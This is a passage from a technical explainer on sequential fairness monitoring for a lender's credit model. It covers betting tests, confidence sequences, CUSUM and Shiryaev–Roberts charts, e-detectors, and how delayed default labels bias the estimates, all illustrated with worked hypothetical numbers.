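The sceptic may choose λ however she likes, provided she uses only past data. A bad choice doesn't break the false-alarm guarantee, but the test may then take very long to detect a disparity. The usual aim is to maximise the average logarithm of the payoff, because that average sets the growth rate of her wealth. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026) show in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* that after n bets, wealth is roughly e raised to the power of n times this average.

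Since the true approval rates are unknown, Chugg and colleagues learn the bet as they go, using a rule called Online Newton Step. In its standard form, with D = Y_A − Y_B for the latest pair, the rule computes u = D/(1 + λD) and moves the bet to

λ + 2.22 × u / (1 + sum of all u² so far),

but never beyond ½ in either direction. The bet starts at zero. It rises after pairs that favour group A and falls after pairs that favour group B, and the steps shrink as the sum of squares grows. Early bets are jumpy, since a single pair in which only the group A applicant gets a loan sends λ straight to its cap.

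The cap keeps the sceptic from betting everything, a mistake Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm". A sceptic whose wealth reaches zero can never recover it, however strong the later evidence.

### The lender's tolerance and Change 1

A test of exact equality is no use to the lender as an alarm because the approval gap is already 0.133 at launch. With a bet of one-third, the sceptic's wealth would pass 20 after about 130 pairs, within a week of launch. The lender therefore sets a tolerance ε of 0.15, just above the launch gap.

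Chugg and colleagues handle a tolerance by splitting the sceptic's money between two games, one for each direction in which the gap might be too large:

payoff 1 = 1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B − ε), payoff 2 = 1 + λ(Y_B − Y_A − ε).

Each game gets half of α, so the test rejects when wealth in either one reaches 2/α, or 40 at the 5% level.

The paper also lets λ go negative in this version, which breaks the guarantee. A negative bet in the first game increases wealth whenever the gap is well below the tolerance. If both groups had an approval rate of 80%, a bet of −0.5 would take wealth past 40 in about 110 pairs, and the monitor would falsely report a disparity. The bet has to stay between 0 and 1/(1 + ε), an upper limit of 0.87 for the lender.

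With λ fixed at 0.5, the first game looks like this:

| Decisions in the pair | Payoff | Share of pairs at launch | Share of pairs after Change 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A approved | 1.425 | 27% | 53% |
| Same decision for both | 0.925 | 60% | 40% |
| Only B approved | 0.425 | 13% | 7% |

At launch the gap is within the tolerance, so the game is slightly unfavourable to the sceptic, with an average payoff of 0.992, and the 5% guarantee holds. Comparing each month's observed gap with 0.15 would give a false alarm in more than one month out of five.

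After Change 1 the gap is 0.467 and the average logarithm of the payoff is 0.101, so the sceptic's wealth typically grows by about 11% a pair. The logarithm of 40 is 3.69, so wealth passes 40 and triggers the alarm after about 37 pairs (3.69/0.101). Group B submits 20 applications a day, so the alarm comes in under two days.

Group A submits more than twice as many applications as group B, so strict pairing discards the extra group A decisions. When one group's decisions arrive faster, Chugg and colleagues wait for a decision from the other group, then bet on the average of those that have accumulated. With two group A decisions for every group B decision, the count drops from 37 to about 33.

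The lender's bet of 0.5 happened to be close to the best constant bet, about 0.58, which would save only two pairs. With λ at 0.1, the alarm would take about 126 pairs. At 0.85, the test would typically lose wealth even though the gap is three times the tolerance, because one pair in fifteen would cut wealth by 98%. If the update had cut group B's approval rate only to 60%, for a gap of 0.20, a constant bet of 0.5 would also lose wealth, and the best constant bet, about 0.12, would need some 1,200 pairs, or two months of applications. The best bet depends on the size of the gap, which is the practical reason to learn λ from the data.

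The figure of 37 also assumes that the test starts with a wealth of 1 on the day of the update. Under the conditions at launch, the same bet loses about 6% of its wealth per pair, so a test that had already run for a month before the update would need about 430 pairs to raise the alarm. A monitor for a change at an unknown time has to avoid this accumulated loss, and CUSUM charts are designed to do so.

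### Confidence sequences

An alarm shows that the gap is above 0.15 but not by how much. A confidence sequence gives an interval for the size of the gap after each pair. By the uniform guarantee described earlier, the probability that every interval contains the true gap is at least 1 − α.

The sceptic can build a confidence sequence by playing a separate game for each possible value m of the gap at the same time, with payoff 1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B − m). Bets in both directions are fair because each game's null hypothesis is that the gap equals m exactly. When her wealth in a game reaches the threshold, she rejects that m, and the remaining values form the current interval. She rejects the true value only if her wealth reaches the threshold in a fair game, and by Ville's inequality the chance that this ever happens is at most α.

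After Change 1, with the lender's bet of 0.5 and the threshold of 40, the lower end of the interval typically reaches 0.15 after 37 pairs, when the alarm is raised, and 0.28 after 100. It stops rising at about 0.35, below the true gap of 0.467. A large bet loses money against values of m that are only slightly wrong, so to narrow the interval further, the sceptic has to make smaller bets against values of m closer to the truth.

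### How the betting test performs

Chugg and colleagues also prove a bound on how long their test takes to reject. If the true gap is Δ and the null hypothesis is equality, the expected number of pairs is at most a constant times

(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α)).

With a tolerance ε, Δ − ε replaces Δ in the bound. If a gap opens only after n pairs, the bound becomes n plus the same expression. Apart from a logarithmic factor, no test can do better in the worst case. The bound shows how the wait scales (halving the excess over the tolerance roughly quadruples it), but it predicts the wait itself poorly. For the lender's gap after Change 1, the constants from the proof give about 3,600 pairs for a test of equality, whereas a constant bet of 0.5 takes about 18.

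Auditors often have to work with data collected for another purpose, in which some kinds of people are over-represented. Chugg and colleagues correct for this by weighting each decision by the person's share of the population divided by their share of the sample. They then scale down the bets so that a heavily weighted case cannot reduce the sceptic's wealth to zero. The method requires every kind of person to have some chance of selection, and it slows the test. If some applicants appear at half their true share, the gap that enters the bound shrinks to a quarter of its size, and the bound grows about sixteenfold.

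An auditor can use earlier results to choose which source to examine next. Sandoval and colleagues prove that the false-alarm guarantee still holds, as long as each choice depends only on past data and the null hypothesis is that none of the sources shows an effect.

Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit card defaults, US census data and health insurance records, using models that violated equality of opportunity. Two of the gaps were small, about 0.03 for the credit data and 0.06 for the insurance data. They compared it with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one. Repeating the permutation test on every new batch at the same significance level produced far too many false alarms. Halving the level with each batch fixed this but made the test slow to reject. The betting test kept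 to its stated false-alarm rate, and at any given rate it almost always detected the gap fastest.

Another experiment on the census data used a fair model for the first 400 steps and then switched to an unfair one. All the tests took longer to reject, and the betting test still beat the corrected permutation test. The corrected test now also failed to control false alarms, with rates above 10% in quite a few cases, because permutation tests assume that the data could have arrived in any order. The betting test's guarantee requires only that the gap be zero at every step while the model is fair. Its power is less certain if a gap opens and then closes, since the theory covers only gaps that stay open.

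These results are good evidence against repeating fixed-sample tests. They are weaker evidence about which sequential test to use, because Chugg and colleagues left other sequential tests out of their experiments and referred readers to earlier work.

### Audits with limited access

The lender can see all its own decisions, but an outside auditor usually has to query the model one case at a time. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, built a test for this situation. After each query it computes

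log( highest probability of the data with a gap above the tolerance / highest probability of the data with a gap within it ).

The auditor reports a violation if the log-likelihood ratio reaches 2.77 and compliance if it falls to −1.56. These thresholds are the logarithms of Wald's 16 and 0.21. As in MaxSPRT, both likelihoods are maximised using the observed data, but here nobody has recalculated the thresholds to allow for this. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore present them as working limits and do not claim exact error rates.

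The audited models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each audit compared men with women at a tolerance of 5 points, using at most 4,000 queries. The table gives the results over 20 runs for one of the models, trained separately on each dataset, when the auditor sees only yes/no predictions.

| Data | Measure | True gap | Average queries | Runs with the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
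| California census survey | Rate of positive predictions | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% |
| Adult census benchmark | Rate of positive predictions | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% |
| California census survey | Equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% |
| Adult census benchmark | Equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% |

In these four audits, the sequential test never gave a wrong verdict, though some runs were inconclusive. A fixed-sample test that used all the available queries was right in 95% to 100% of runs. The sequential test saves many queries when the gap is far from the tolerance, but when the gap is close to it, many runs use every available query without reaching a verdict.

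Letting the auditor see the model's logits (its raw scores before conversion to probabilities) sometimes helped. It cut the first audit in the table from 2,349 queries to 708, but brought no consistent gain for equal opportunity. With logits, the test also compares average logits instead of decisions, and the gap between groups can differ in size between the two.

Equal opportunity was also harder to test because it concerns only people whose true outcome is positive, 3,362 of them in the Adult data. Pitsiorlas and colleagues could identify them because their benchmark data had labels for everyone, as did the data Chugg and colleagues used. The lender has no labels for people it refuses, so it cannot run this test on its own records.

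It can run the test on approvals, but that test uses only decision-day records, and no monitor limited to those records can detect Change 2, the employer's closure. To profit from Change 2, the sceptic would have to bet on defaults, which she can do only as the repayment records come in.

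## CUSUM charts and other monitors for a change

The lender's betting test loses wealth while the approval gap stays within the tolerance, so it is slow to detect a late change. If Change 1, the model fault, began after a year of normal operation, the test would need about 4,800 pairs of applications, or eight months, to detect it.

Change monitors discard old evidence that a system was behaving well. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard set-up, in which the data follow one distribution up to an unknown change-point and another afterwards. A monitor should raise the alarm soon after that point and rarely before it.

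The main example here is Change 2, the employer's closure, which raises the default rate among group B's approved borrowers from 7% to 12%. We assume that the lender learns how each loan turns out on the day it grants the loan. No real lender does, and the next section drops this assumption.

### Page's chart

The simplest chart for detecting a change is the Shewhart chart from factory quality control, which compares each new figure with a fixed limit. The lender could count the defaults among each month's 400 group B loans and raise an alarm at 42 or more. At a 7% default rate it expects 28, and a false alarm occurs about once in 14 years. After Change 2, the chart has an 84% chance of raising an alarm in the first month. It is much slower to detect small changes. If the rate rose only to 9%, each month would have a 17% chance of an alarm and the average wait would be six months, because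 the chart ignores the previous months' counts.

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps that information. Each case gets a score, the logarithm of Wald's ratio for that case:

score = log( probability of the outcome after the change / probability of the outcome before it ).

The chart starts at zero and adds the scores, but never goes below zero:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + score of case n).

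A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running score W reaches a limit h. To detect a rise in the default rate from 7% to 12%, each default adds log(0.12/0.07) = 0.539 and each repayment subtracts 0.055, so about ten repayments cancel one default. The sum of these scores falls by an average of 0.014 per loan at the old default rate, which keeps W near zero, and rises by an average of 0.016 per loan at the new rate.

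Stopping at zero removes the old evidence, so W is never further than h from an alarm, however many good months came before. In effect, the chart runs Wald's test from every possible starting date and reports the most suspicious result. A CUSUM chart built for a rise to 9%, with false alarms as rare as the Shewhart chart's, would detect that rise in under four months instead of six.

Surgeons often use a chart without the reset, which adds up expected deaths minus observed deaths. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, point out that a surgeon's earlier good results can delay this chart's detection of a later decline. They simulated a surgeon with a normal death rate of 10% who lost patients 94 to 99 in a row. At patient 100, the CUSUM chart was above its limit in practically every run, while the chart without a reset was above its limit in 32% of runs. Neither chart detected small changes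 well. When the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after patient 100, the CUSUM chart was above its limit at patient 200 in only 12% of runs, compared with 7% for the chart without a reset.

### Setting the limit

Two quantities describe the performance of a CUSUM chart. The average run length is the average number of cases before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average number of cases between a change and the alarm.

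Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, compared monitors by their worst-case average delay in detecting a change, taken over all possible times of the change and all possible data before it. A CUSUM chart's average delay is longest when the chart is at zero when the change occurs.

His analysis also gives a simple rule for the limit h. If nothing has changed, the average run length is at least e^h. The chart is equivalent to a series of one-sided Wald tests, with a new test starting at every loan, and it reaches h when one of these tests does. Without a change, each test has a chance of at most e^−h of ever reaching h, by Ville's inequality, so on average at least e^h tests have to start before one of them raises a false alarm.

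Suppose the lender accepts one false alarm in ten years. Then the calculation for group B is:

1. Ten years at 400 loans a month is 48,000 loans.
2. Setting e^h to 48,000 gives h ≈ 10.8.
3. After Change 2 the chart rises by 0.0160 per loan on average.
4. Reaching the limit takes about 10.8/0.0160 ≈ 670 loans, or 1.7 months.

In that time the lender sees about 80 defaults instead of the usual 47.

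The average rise per loan in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions. The main theoretical result, set out by Xie and colleagues, is that as false alarms become rarer, the delay of the best possible monitor approaches the logarithm of the average run length divided by this divergence. The CUSUM chart achieves this delay. Later work proved that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at any false-alarm rate.

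The rule based on e^h is cautious, though. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) used a limit of 4.5 for heart surgery. At that limit the rule guarantees an average run length of only 90 patients, but they calculated the actual figure as around 9,600 by rounding the chart's value to about 250 levels and treating it as a Markov chain. The gap arises because the rule treats the test that starts at each loan as a separate chance of a false alarm, while neighbouring tests share almost all their data and tend to raise false alarms together.

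The true average run length for the lender's scores is roughly 90 times e^h, where h is the chart's limit. With a limit of 10.8, false alarms would occur about once in 900 years. A limit of about 6.3 is enough to keep them to one in ten years, and it cuts the average delay from the cautious figure of 670 loans to about 340, or less than a month of lending.

A chart with the lower limit is more sensitive to an error in the launch rate. If group B's true default rate at launch were 8% instead of 7%, a chart with a limit of 6.3 would give a false alarm roughly every year and a half. With a limit of 10.8, false alarms would still be close to twenty years apart. A lender with only one year of repayment records for a small group cannot rule out an error of that size.

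### The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, uses the same Wald ratios but adds up the results of the tests that started at each loan, where the CUSUM chart takes the largest. The sum has a simple formula:

R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) × Wald's ratio for case n.

If nothing has changed, the average value of R after n cases is exactly n, so setting the alarm at R = 48,000 guarantees, without further calculation, an average run length of at least 48,000 cases. The bound is fairly tight for the lender, whose true figure is about 58,000 loans. The procedure detects Change 2 after roughly 380 loans, only a little later than the CUSUM chart with the carefully tuned limit.

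*Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) sets out the theory, in which CUSUM is optimal under Lorden's worst-case measure of delay and Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal under a measure that averages the delay over all possible times of the change. In practice, the choice between them matters less than the choice of control limit.

### Scoring each case against its own risk

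A group's default rate can rise because its borrowers are repaying less well or because the lender is approving a riskier mix of borrowers. If a rival bank wins over all of group B's low-band customers, the lender's remaining group B loans all go to the medium band, and the group's default rate rises from 7% to 10% although neither band's default rate has changed. The lender's CUSUM chart drifts upwards when the group's rate is above about 9.3%, so it will eventually raise an alarm.

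Steiner and colleagues solved this problem for surgeons, whose patients differ enormously. They studied 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998, and used the first two years to fit a model of each patient's risk of dying within 30 days. Predicted risks ranged from 2.5% to 86%. The risk-adjusted CUSUM scores each patient against their own predicted risk p. It is designed to detect a multiplication of the odds of death by a chosen factor R, often 2:

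- if the patient dies, the score is log( R / (1 − p + Rp) );
- if the patient survives, the score is log( 1 / (1 − p + Rp) ).

With R = 2, the death of a patient at 2.5% risk adds 0.67 and survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient at about 54% risk, death adds only 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43.

Risk adjustment removed two signals. Trainee surgeons had a death rate of 2.5%, against 6.6% for the whole centre, and in March 1995 the ordinary chart signalled that they were doing unusually well. The risk-adjusted chart gave no such signal, because the trainees had received easier cases. The ordinary chart also signalled poor results for an experienced surgeon in late 1994, and that signal disappeared after adjustment too.

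The lender can use each band's default rate as p. In the low band, a default then adds 0.654 and a repayment subtracts 0.039. In the medium band, a default adds 0.598 and a repayment subtracts 0.095. The loss of the low-band customers no longer pushes the chart upwards, but Change 2 still does. With a limit of 10.8, the average delay in detecting it is about 680 loans, almost the same as before.

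The chart's accuracy depends on the predicted risks. Steiner and colleagues warn that some risk factors depend on the surgeon's own judgement, so a surgeon who overstates them will always seem to do better than predicted. Similarly, if a credit model overstates group B's risk, the group's outcomes will look better than predicted on the lender's chart. The lender should therefore take p from a frozen copy of the launch model, as it does for conditional approval rates, and not from the model it is monitoring.

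Risk adjustment also limits what a chart can find. Under Change 1, group B's approved borrowers all come from the low band and default at the predicted 4%, so the fault appears only in approvals, not in a risk-adjusted chart of defaults.

### One chart per group

The most direct way to monitor two groups is to run a chart for each. If both charts raise an alarm, the likely cause is something that affects everyone, such as a recession. An alarm for group B alone suggests a growing disparity, although the lack of an alarm for group A is weak evidence that nothing has changed there.

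At the same false alarm rate, a chart takes longer to detect a given change in a smaller group. Suppose the lender allows each chart one false alarm in ten years. Group A has 1,120 loans a month, or 134,400 in ten years, and needs a limit of 11.8. If its default odds rose by the same proportion as group B's do under Change 2, its default rate would go from 6.25% to 10.8%. The chart would take about 810 loans to detect this, compared with 670 for group B, but group A supplies that many in about three weeks, while group B takes seven weeks to supply its 670. To detect the change equally fast in both groups, the lender would have to accept more false alarms for the smaller one.

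Each group can also have a second chart to detect a fall. Steiner and colleagues ran charts for a doubling and a halving of the odds of death side by side. They did this because the chart for increases loses sensitivity if the expected rate is too high, and the chart for decreases will reveal the error. For the lender, an unadjusted chart for a fall from 7% to 4% would catch Change 1 only after about 1,330 loans, which would take more than six months with group B's approvals down to 200 a month.

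There is little direct evidence on how well such charts detect unfairness. In the master's thesis *Towards Fair ML*, Kruyt (2023) compared a Shewhart chart, a CUSUM chart, a weighted moving average and two sequential tests on thirteen artificial datasets with different kinds of bias. The three most effective methods were CUSUM and the two sequential tests, and Kruyt recommends combining several methods. Because the datasets were artificial, the ranking may not hold for a real lender.

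Staff also have to understand the chart. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes the plot of observed minus expected events as simple and intuitive for surgeons without statistical training. Steiner and Woodall suggest showing staff a plot of this type and using a risk-adjusted CUSUM in the background to generate the alarms.

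### E-detectors and a chart for the gap

All the charts so far require the lender to specify the distribution of the data before and after the change. This makes it harder to monitor the gap directly, because a 13-point gap between approval rates could come from 80% and 67% or from 50% and 37%. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) removes this requirement by building change monitors out of betting tests.

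Recall the sceptic whose wealth, in a fair game, can never be expected to exceed the 1 she started with. Now suppose she receives another 1 before every round and starts a new game with it, while the old games continue. If nothing has changed, her total wealth across all the games after n rounds is at most n on average. An e-detector is any non-negative running measure M with this property, even when the monitor stops at a time that depends on the data:

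average of M at the stopping time ≤ average stopping time.

If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches or exceeds 1/α, the average time to a false alarm must be at least 1/α.

Shin and colleagues give two versions. With L_n as the payoff of round n,

Shiryaev–Roberts version: M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1),

CUSUM version: M_n = L_n × max(M_{n−1}, 1).

If L is Wald's ratio, these are the two classical procedures, and the CUSUM version is the exponential of the usual chart, apart from the exact treatment of the reset. L can also be any other payoff whose average is at most 1 before the change. At the same limit of 1/α, the Shiryaev–Roberts version always raises the alarm at least as early as the CUSUM version, so Shin and colleagues recommend it when too little is known about the data before the change to calculate a limit below 1/α for the CUSUM version.

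One example monitors the points differences of a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. The method assumes only that the points difference in a game never exceeds 80 and that the team's average difference was at most −1 before any change. Scores need not follow a known distribution or vary equally from season to season. The monitor was set to an average run length of at least 1,000 games, meaning that without a change it would run for more than ten seasons on average before a false alarm. It detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

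For the approval gap, the lender can reuse the payoff from the betting test, 1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B − 0.15), and run a second detector for gaps in the other direction. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the lender monitors the average of the two. At 600 pairs a month, allowing one false alarm in ten years gives an alarm limit of 72,000. With a bet of λ = 0.5, Change 1 triggers the alarm after about 120 pairs, or six days, whether the change comes in the first week or the tenth year.

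Averaging also helps with the choice of bet. If the lender splits its money equally between bets of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, its total is never less than a third of what it would have had by putting everything on the best of the three. Under Change 1, this requires at most 11 more pairs. The monitor can then also detect a gap of only 0.20, where a bet of 0.5 tends to lose money, although detection would take about seven months. Shin and colleagues note that picking the best bet in hindsight, instead of averaging, generally breaks the guarantee.

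The same method works for defaults. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points for the gap in default rates, the payoff for a pair of approved loans is 1 + λ(D_B − D_A − 0.02), where D is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. Change 2 raises this gap from 0.75 to 5.75 points. Even with the best constant bet, about 0.23, the alarm takes around 2,650 pairs, or more than six months. The CUSUM chart for group B needs 670 loans because it uses a known launch rate, has no tolerance, and is unaffected by chance variation in group A's defaults. A lender with a reliable launch rate should also run a CUSUM chart for each group, and use the gap chart to establish that the disparity has passed the tolerance.

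### What the newer work on e-detectors adds

An average run length of 48,000 loans does not rule out frequent early false alarms. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm at the first case with probability one-half and otherwise at the seventh has an average run length of four. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors do not have this weakness. With a limit of b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t cases is at most t/b. For a detector with a limit of 48,000 on group B's loans, that probability is at most 0.8% in the first month and 10% in the first year.

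The paper also proves a converse for a stronger form of this bound, in which t may be any stopping time chosen from the data and the bound uses the average of t. For every alarm rule that satisfies this form, some e-detector produces exactly the same alarms. A lender that wants this protection therefore loses nothing by considering only e-detectors.

The protection makes an e-detector less likely to catch a change immediately when it comes right at the start. Ramdas compares charts with an average run length of 100 on normally distributed data whose mean jumps by one standard deviation. A chart with a loose limit for the first case catches an immediate jump on that case 39% of the time, while an e-detector can do so at most 9% of the time. But the loose first limit requires a stricter limit later, which raises the worst-case average delay from 10.8 cases to 11.5. The loose first limit may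 be worthwhile just after a model update, when faults are most likely.

Ramdas also allows stating the false-alarm guarantee in cases instead of time. If the number of applications halves, a monitor that counts applications will give half as many false alarms per year, without any change to its limit.

The detectors of Shin and colleagues require a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable distributions, such as a gap of at most 0.15 before the change and more than 0.15 after it. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, remove this requirement. Their detector computes a Shiryaev–Roberts sum of evidence against each distribution that the data might have followed all along. It tracks the smallest sum, so it raises an alarm only when even the best explanation without a change has become implausible. It finds changes in either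 direction. One version works for any data between 0 and 1, so the lender could use it on group B's defaults without knowing the default rate at launch.

The method in the main part of the paper assumes independent cases from one fixed distribution before the change. The monitor also needs a stretch of normal data before the change, because a disparity present from the first day does not register as a change. It will also raise an alarm when a gap narrows. It therefore suits a lender that wants to know whether anything has changed, but it cannot replace a tolerance.

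### An all-time guarantee or a controlled frequency

A betting test has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm. An e-detector with an average run length of ten years will probably give one eventually. The two differ less in detection speed than one might expect, because a monitor can restart its betting tests and still keep the all-time guarantee. Shin and colleagues note that this works if the games' starting stakes add up to no more than 1. Later games then start with very small stakes, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

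The table shows roughly how many pairs of applications each monitor needs to detect Change 1, depending on when it happens. All three monitors use a bet of 0.5 and cover gaps in both directions. In the restarted test, the stake for the game that starts at pair s shrinks slightly faster than 1/s, following a formula that Saha and Ramdas suggest.

| Monitor | False alarms | Change at the start | Change after 1 year | Change after 10 years |
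|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single betting test | 5% chance ever | 37 | 4,800 | 48,000 |
| Restarted tests with shrinking stakes | 5% chance ever | 42 | 180 | 200 |
| E-detector | At most one in ten years on average | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The single test is the fastest if the gap exists when monitoring starts, but it is almost useless for detecting a change that comes years later. It suits an outside auditor who must decide once whether the lender's gap exceeds the tolerance, and for whom a false accusation would be a serious mistake. The restarted tests take only three or four days longer than the e-detector to detect Change 1. The extra delay is longer for a small gap, because each pair adds less evidence.

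The e-detector and the CUSUM chart suit the lender's own staff, who will run the monitor for as long as the model is in use. After an alarm, they can investigate, reset the chart to zero and carry on, and false alarms will still come no more than once in ten years on average. The all-time guarantee doesn't extend past a reset. Each new test adds up to another 5% chance of a false alarm, so a lender that restarts after every alarm has no limit on the total number of false ones.

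## Outcomes that arrive late

The CUSUM chart in the previous section needed about 670 loans, or 1.7 months of lending to group B, to detect Change 2, the employer's closure. That figure left out the twelve months it takes for a loan's default label to become final. The first loans granted after the closure get their labels in month 12, and the chart then needs 1.7 months of labelled loans, so the alarm comes 13.7 months after the closure.

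By then the lender has granted about 5,500 more loans to group B, which it cannot take back after the alarm. About 270 more of those borrowers will default than would have at the launch rate. The more carefully calculated limit halves the statistical delay, but this saves less than a month out of 13.7. The chart for the gap between the groups needs more than six months of loans, so it would raise its alarm more than eighteen months after the closure.

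### A weaker signal that arrives sooner

The lender could instead monitor an earlier signal, whether each borrower is behind on payments three months into the loan. Suppose that after the closure this delinquency rate rises from 3% to 5% in group B. The change is harder to detect than a rise in defaults from 7% to 12%, and the chart climbs by only 0.0057 per loan on average instead of 0.0160. With the same false-alarm setting, the chart needs about 1,880 loans, or 4.7 months of lending, to raise an alarm. The first observations arrive after three months, so the alarm comes at 7.7 months. By then the lender has made about 3,100 loans since the closure and can expect about 155 extra defaults from them.

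A surrogate outcome, a term from medicine, is a measure that stands in for a later outcome. Strictly, a surrogate requires that borrowers with the same early status have the same chance of eventual default in both groups, before and after the change. Any change in defaults must then appear in the early signal, and the lender can convert changes in that signal into changes in defaults.

The lender's figures rule this out. If the strict condition held, two more delinquent borrowers per hundred could add at most two defaults per hundred, so group B's default rate could not rise above 9%. It rises to 12%, so borrowers with the same three-month record must now default more often than before. A lender that used the old default rates to predict defaults from three-month delinquency would underestimate the increase by more than half.

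For an alarm, the early rate only has to rise when defaults are going to rise and stay steady otherwise, and this relationship has to be the same in both groups. Even this can fail. If the employer had given its workers four months' severance pay, group B's borrowers would still be up to date at three months and the chart would show no change. If it had only moved payday by two weeks, many borrowers would fall behind briefly and catch up, and the chart would trigger an alarm even though the default rate would not rise.

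More data on the early signal will not expose such an error. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in customer service, where scoring a case with a language model is cheap and human review is expensive. They prove that if the score's bias differs between the options under comparison, no number of scores is enough to guarantee the right choice. In a simulation with such a bias, choosing by the scores alone never picked the right option. They propose reviewing some cases by hand and correcting the scores by the average error. The lender can do something similar with loans that have reached twelve months, by checking how often early delinquency was followed by default in each group. This correction is always about a year out of date, though, which is a weakness if the link between early delinquency and default has changed.

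Running both charts is sensible and adds little delay. Two charts that each give one false alarm in ten years give about two between them. To get back to one, the lender raises both limits by log 2, or 0.69, which lengthens the wait by about 120 loans on the early chart and about 40 on the default chart. The lender can then investigate an early alarm and use the default chart to confirm or refute it later.

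### Why unfinished loans mislead

The lender could also try to use defaults as they happen, but defaults and repayments become known at different times. A borrower who never pays misses the first instalment after one month and is in default 90 days later, in month four. A borrower who pays every instalment has a final label only in month twelve. So any loan less than a year old with a final label is a default, unless the borrower paid it off early.

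Suppose group B's defaults fall evenly over months four to twelve. Eighteen months after launch, with nothing wrong, the lender has made 7,200 loans to group B, and 308 of them have defaulted so far. Dividing 308 by 7,200 gives a default rate of 4.3%, below the true rate of 7%, because it counts unfinished loans as good ones. Yin and colleagues measured this mistake in mortgages. An analyst might try to correct it by keeping only loans with final labels, but that gives 10.6%, which is too high.

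Groups that default at different speeds will then appear to have different default rates even when their true rates are equal. In a hypothetical portfolio, both groups have a true default rate of 7%, but group B's defaults fall in months four to nine and group A's in months seven to twelve. Among loans with final labels, the default rate is 11.8% for group B and 9.3% for group A. This 2.5-point gap exceeds the lender's tolerance of 2 points, so the monitor would raise an alarm.

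Defaults may arrive at different speeds because of the borrowers' circumstances or because of the lender. Under the BIS rules, a borrower counts as in default once the lender judges that they are unlikely to repay in full. If staff make that judgment sooner for borrowers in group B, the group's defaults will arrive earlier even if no more of its borrowers fail to pay.

### Comparing loans at the same age

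The simplest remedy is to compare loans at the same age. The lender groups loans into cohorts by the month they were granted, waits until a cohort is, say, seven months old, and calculates the share that has defaulted by then. Every loan in the cohort has been observed for the same seven months, so none is miscounted because it has had less time to default.

Measuring loans at a younger age gives an earlier result, but fewer defaults will have occurred by then. The table shows the results for Change 2, with defaults spread evenly over months four to twelve and the usual limit of 10.8. The last row uses the twelve-month label.

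| What the lender checks in group B | Rate at launch | Rate after Change 2 | Loans needed | Alarm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind on payments at month 3 | 3% | 5% | 1,880 | 7.7 months |
| Default by month 4 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6,560 | 20.4 months |
| Default by month 6 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 2,140 | 11.4 months |
| Default by month 7 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 1,590 | 11.0 months |
| Default by month 9 | 4.7% | 8.0% | 1,040 | 11.6 months |
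| Default by month 12 | 7% | 12% | 670 | 13.7 months |

Month seven is the best age, but it saves less than three months, and months six and nine are only slightly worse. Month four is much worse than waiting for the full label. Delinquency does better than any default measure because more borrowers fall behind than default in the first few months.

Comparing loans at equal ages removes the bias from unfinished loans, but not the effect of one group defaulting sooner than the other. In the example where both groups end at 7%, group B's default rate is 3.5 points higher at month seven, and the gap closes by month twelve. A lender that monitors at month seven therefore needs a tolerance for the gap at that age, set from cohorts that finished their year before monitoring began.

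### Survival curves and loans repaid early

Survival analysis uses each loan for as long as the lender has observed it, whereas a comparison at month seven ignores what older loans do later and what younger loans have done so far. The hazard at a given age is the share of loans still open at that age that default in the next month. In the lender's eighteen months of data, fifteen cohorts totaling 6,000 loans have reached month four, and about 47 of those loans default in that month, a hazard of 0.78%. The analyst calculates a hazard for each month of age, subtracts each from 1, and multiplies the results to get the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of loans that reach month twelve without defaulting. The default rate it implies is 7%, which is correct, while the two shortcuts gave 4.3% and 10.6%.

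Hazard estimates for recent loans assume that conditions have stayed the same, because these loans haven't yet reached the later months and the hazards for those months come from older cohorts. *Causal inference with staggered entries and effects that change over calendar time* (Gasparollo and Stensrud, 2026) examines this problem in medical studies where patients enrol at different dates and the study ends for everyone on the same day. It shows that at each length of follow-up, the usual survival curve estimates the hazard of people who joined early enough to be followed that long. This equals the hazard for everyone only if people who joined later would have fared the same.

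Change 2 breaks that assumption. Suppose the lender draws the curve six months after the closure, using the last eighteen cohorts, six of which came after the closure. Only the hazards for months four to six include any loans made under the new conditions, and even there older loans outnumber them. The curve is almost useless as a warning because it estimates a default rate of 7.2% when new borrowers are heading for 12%.

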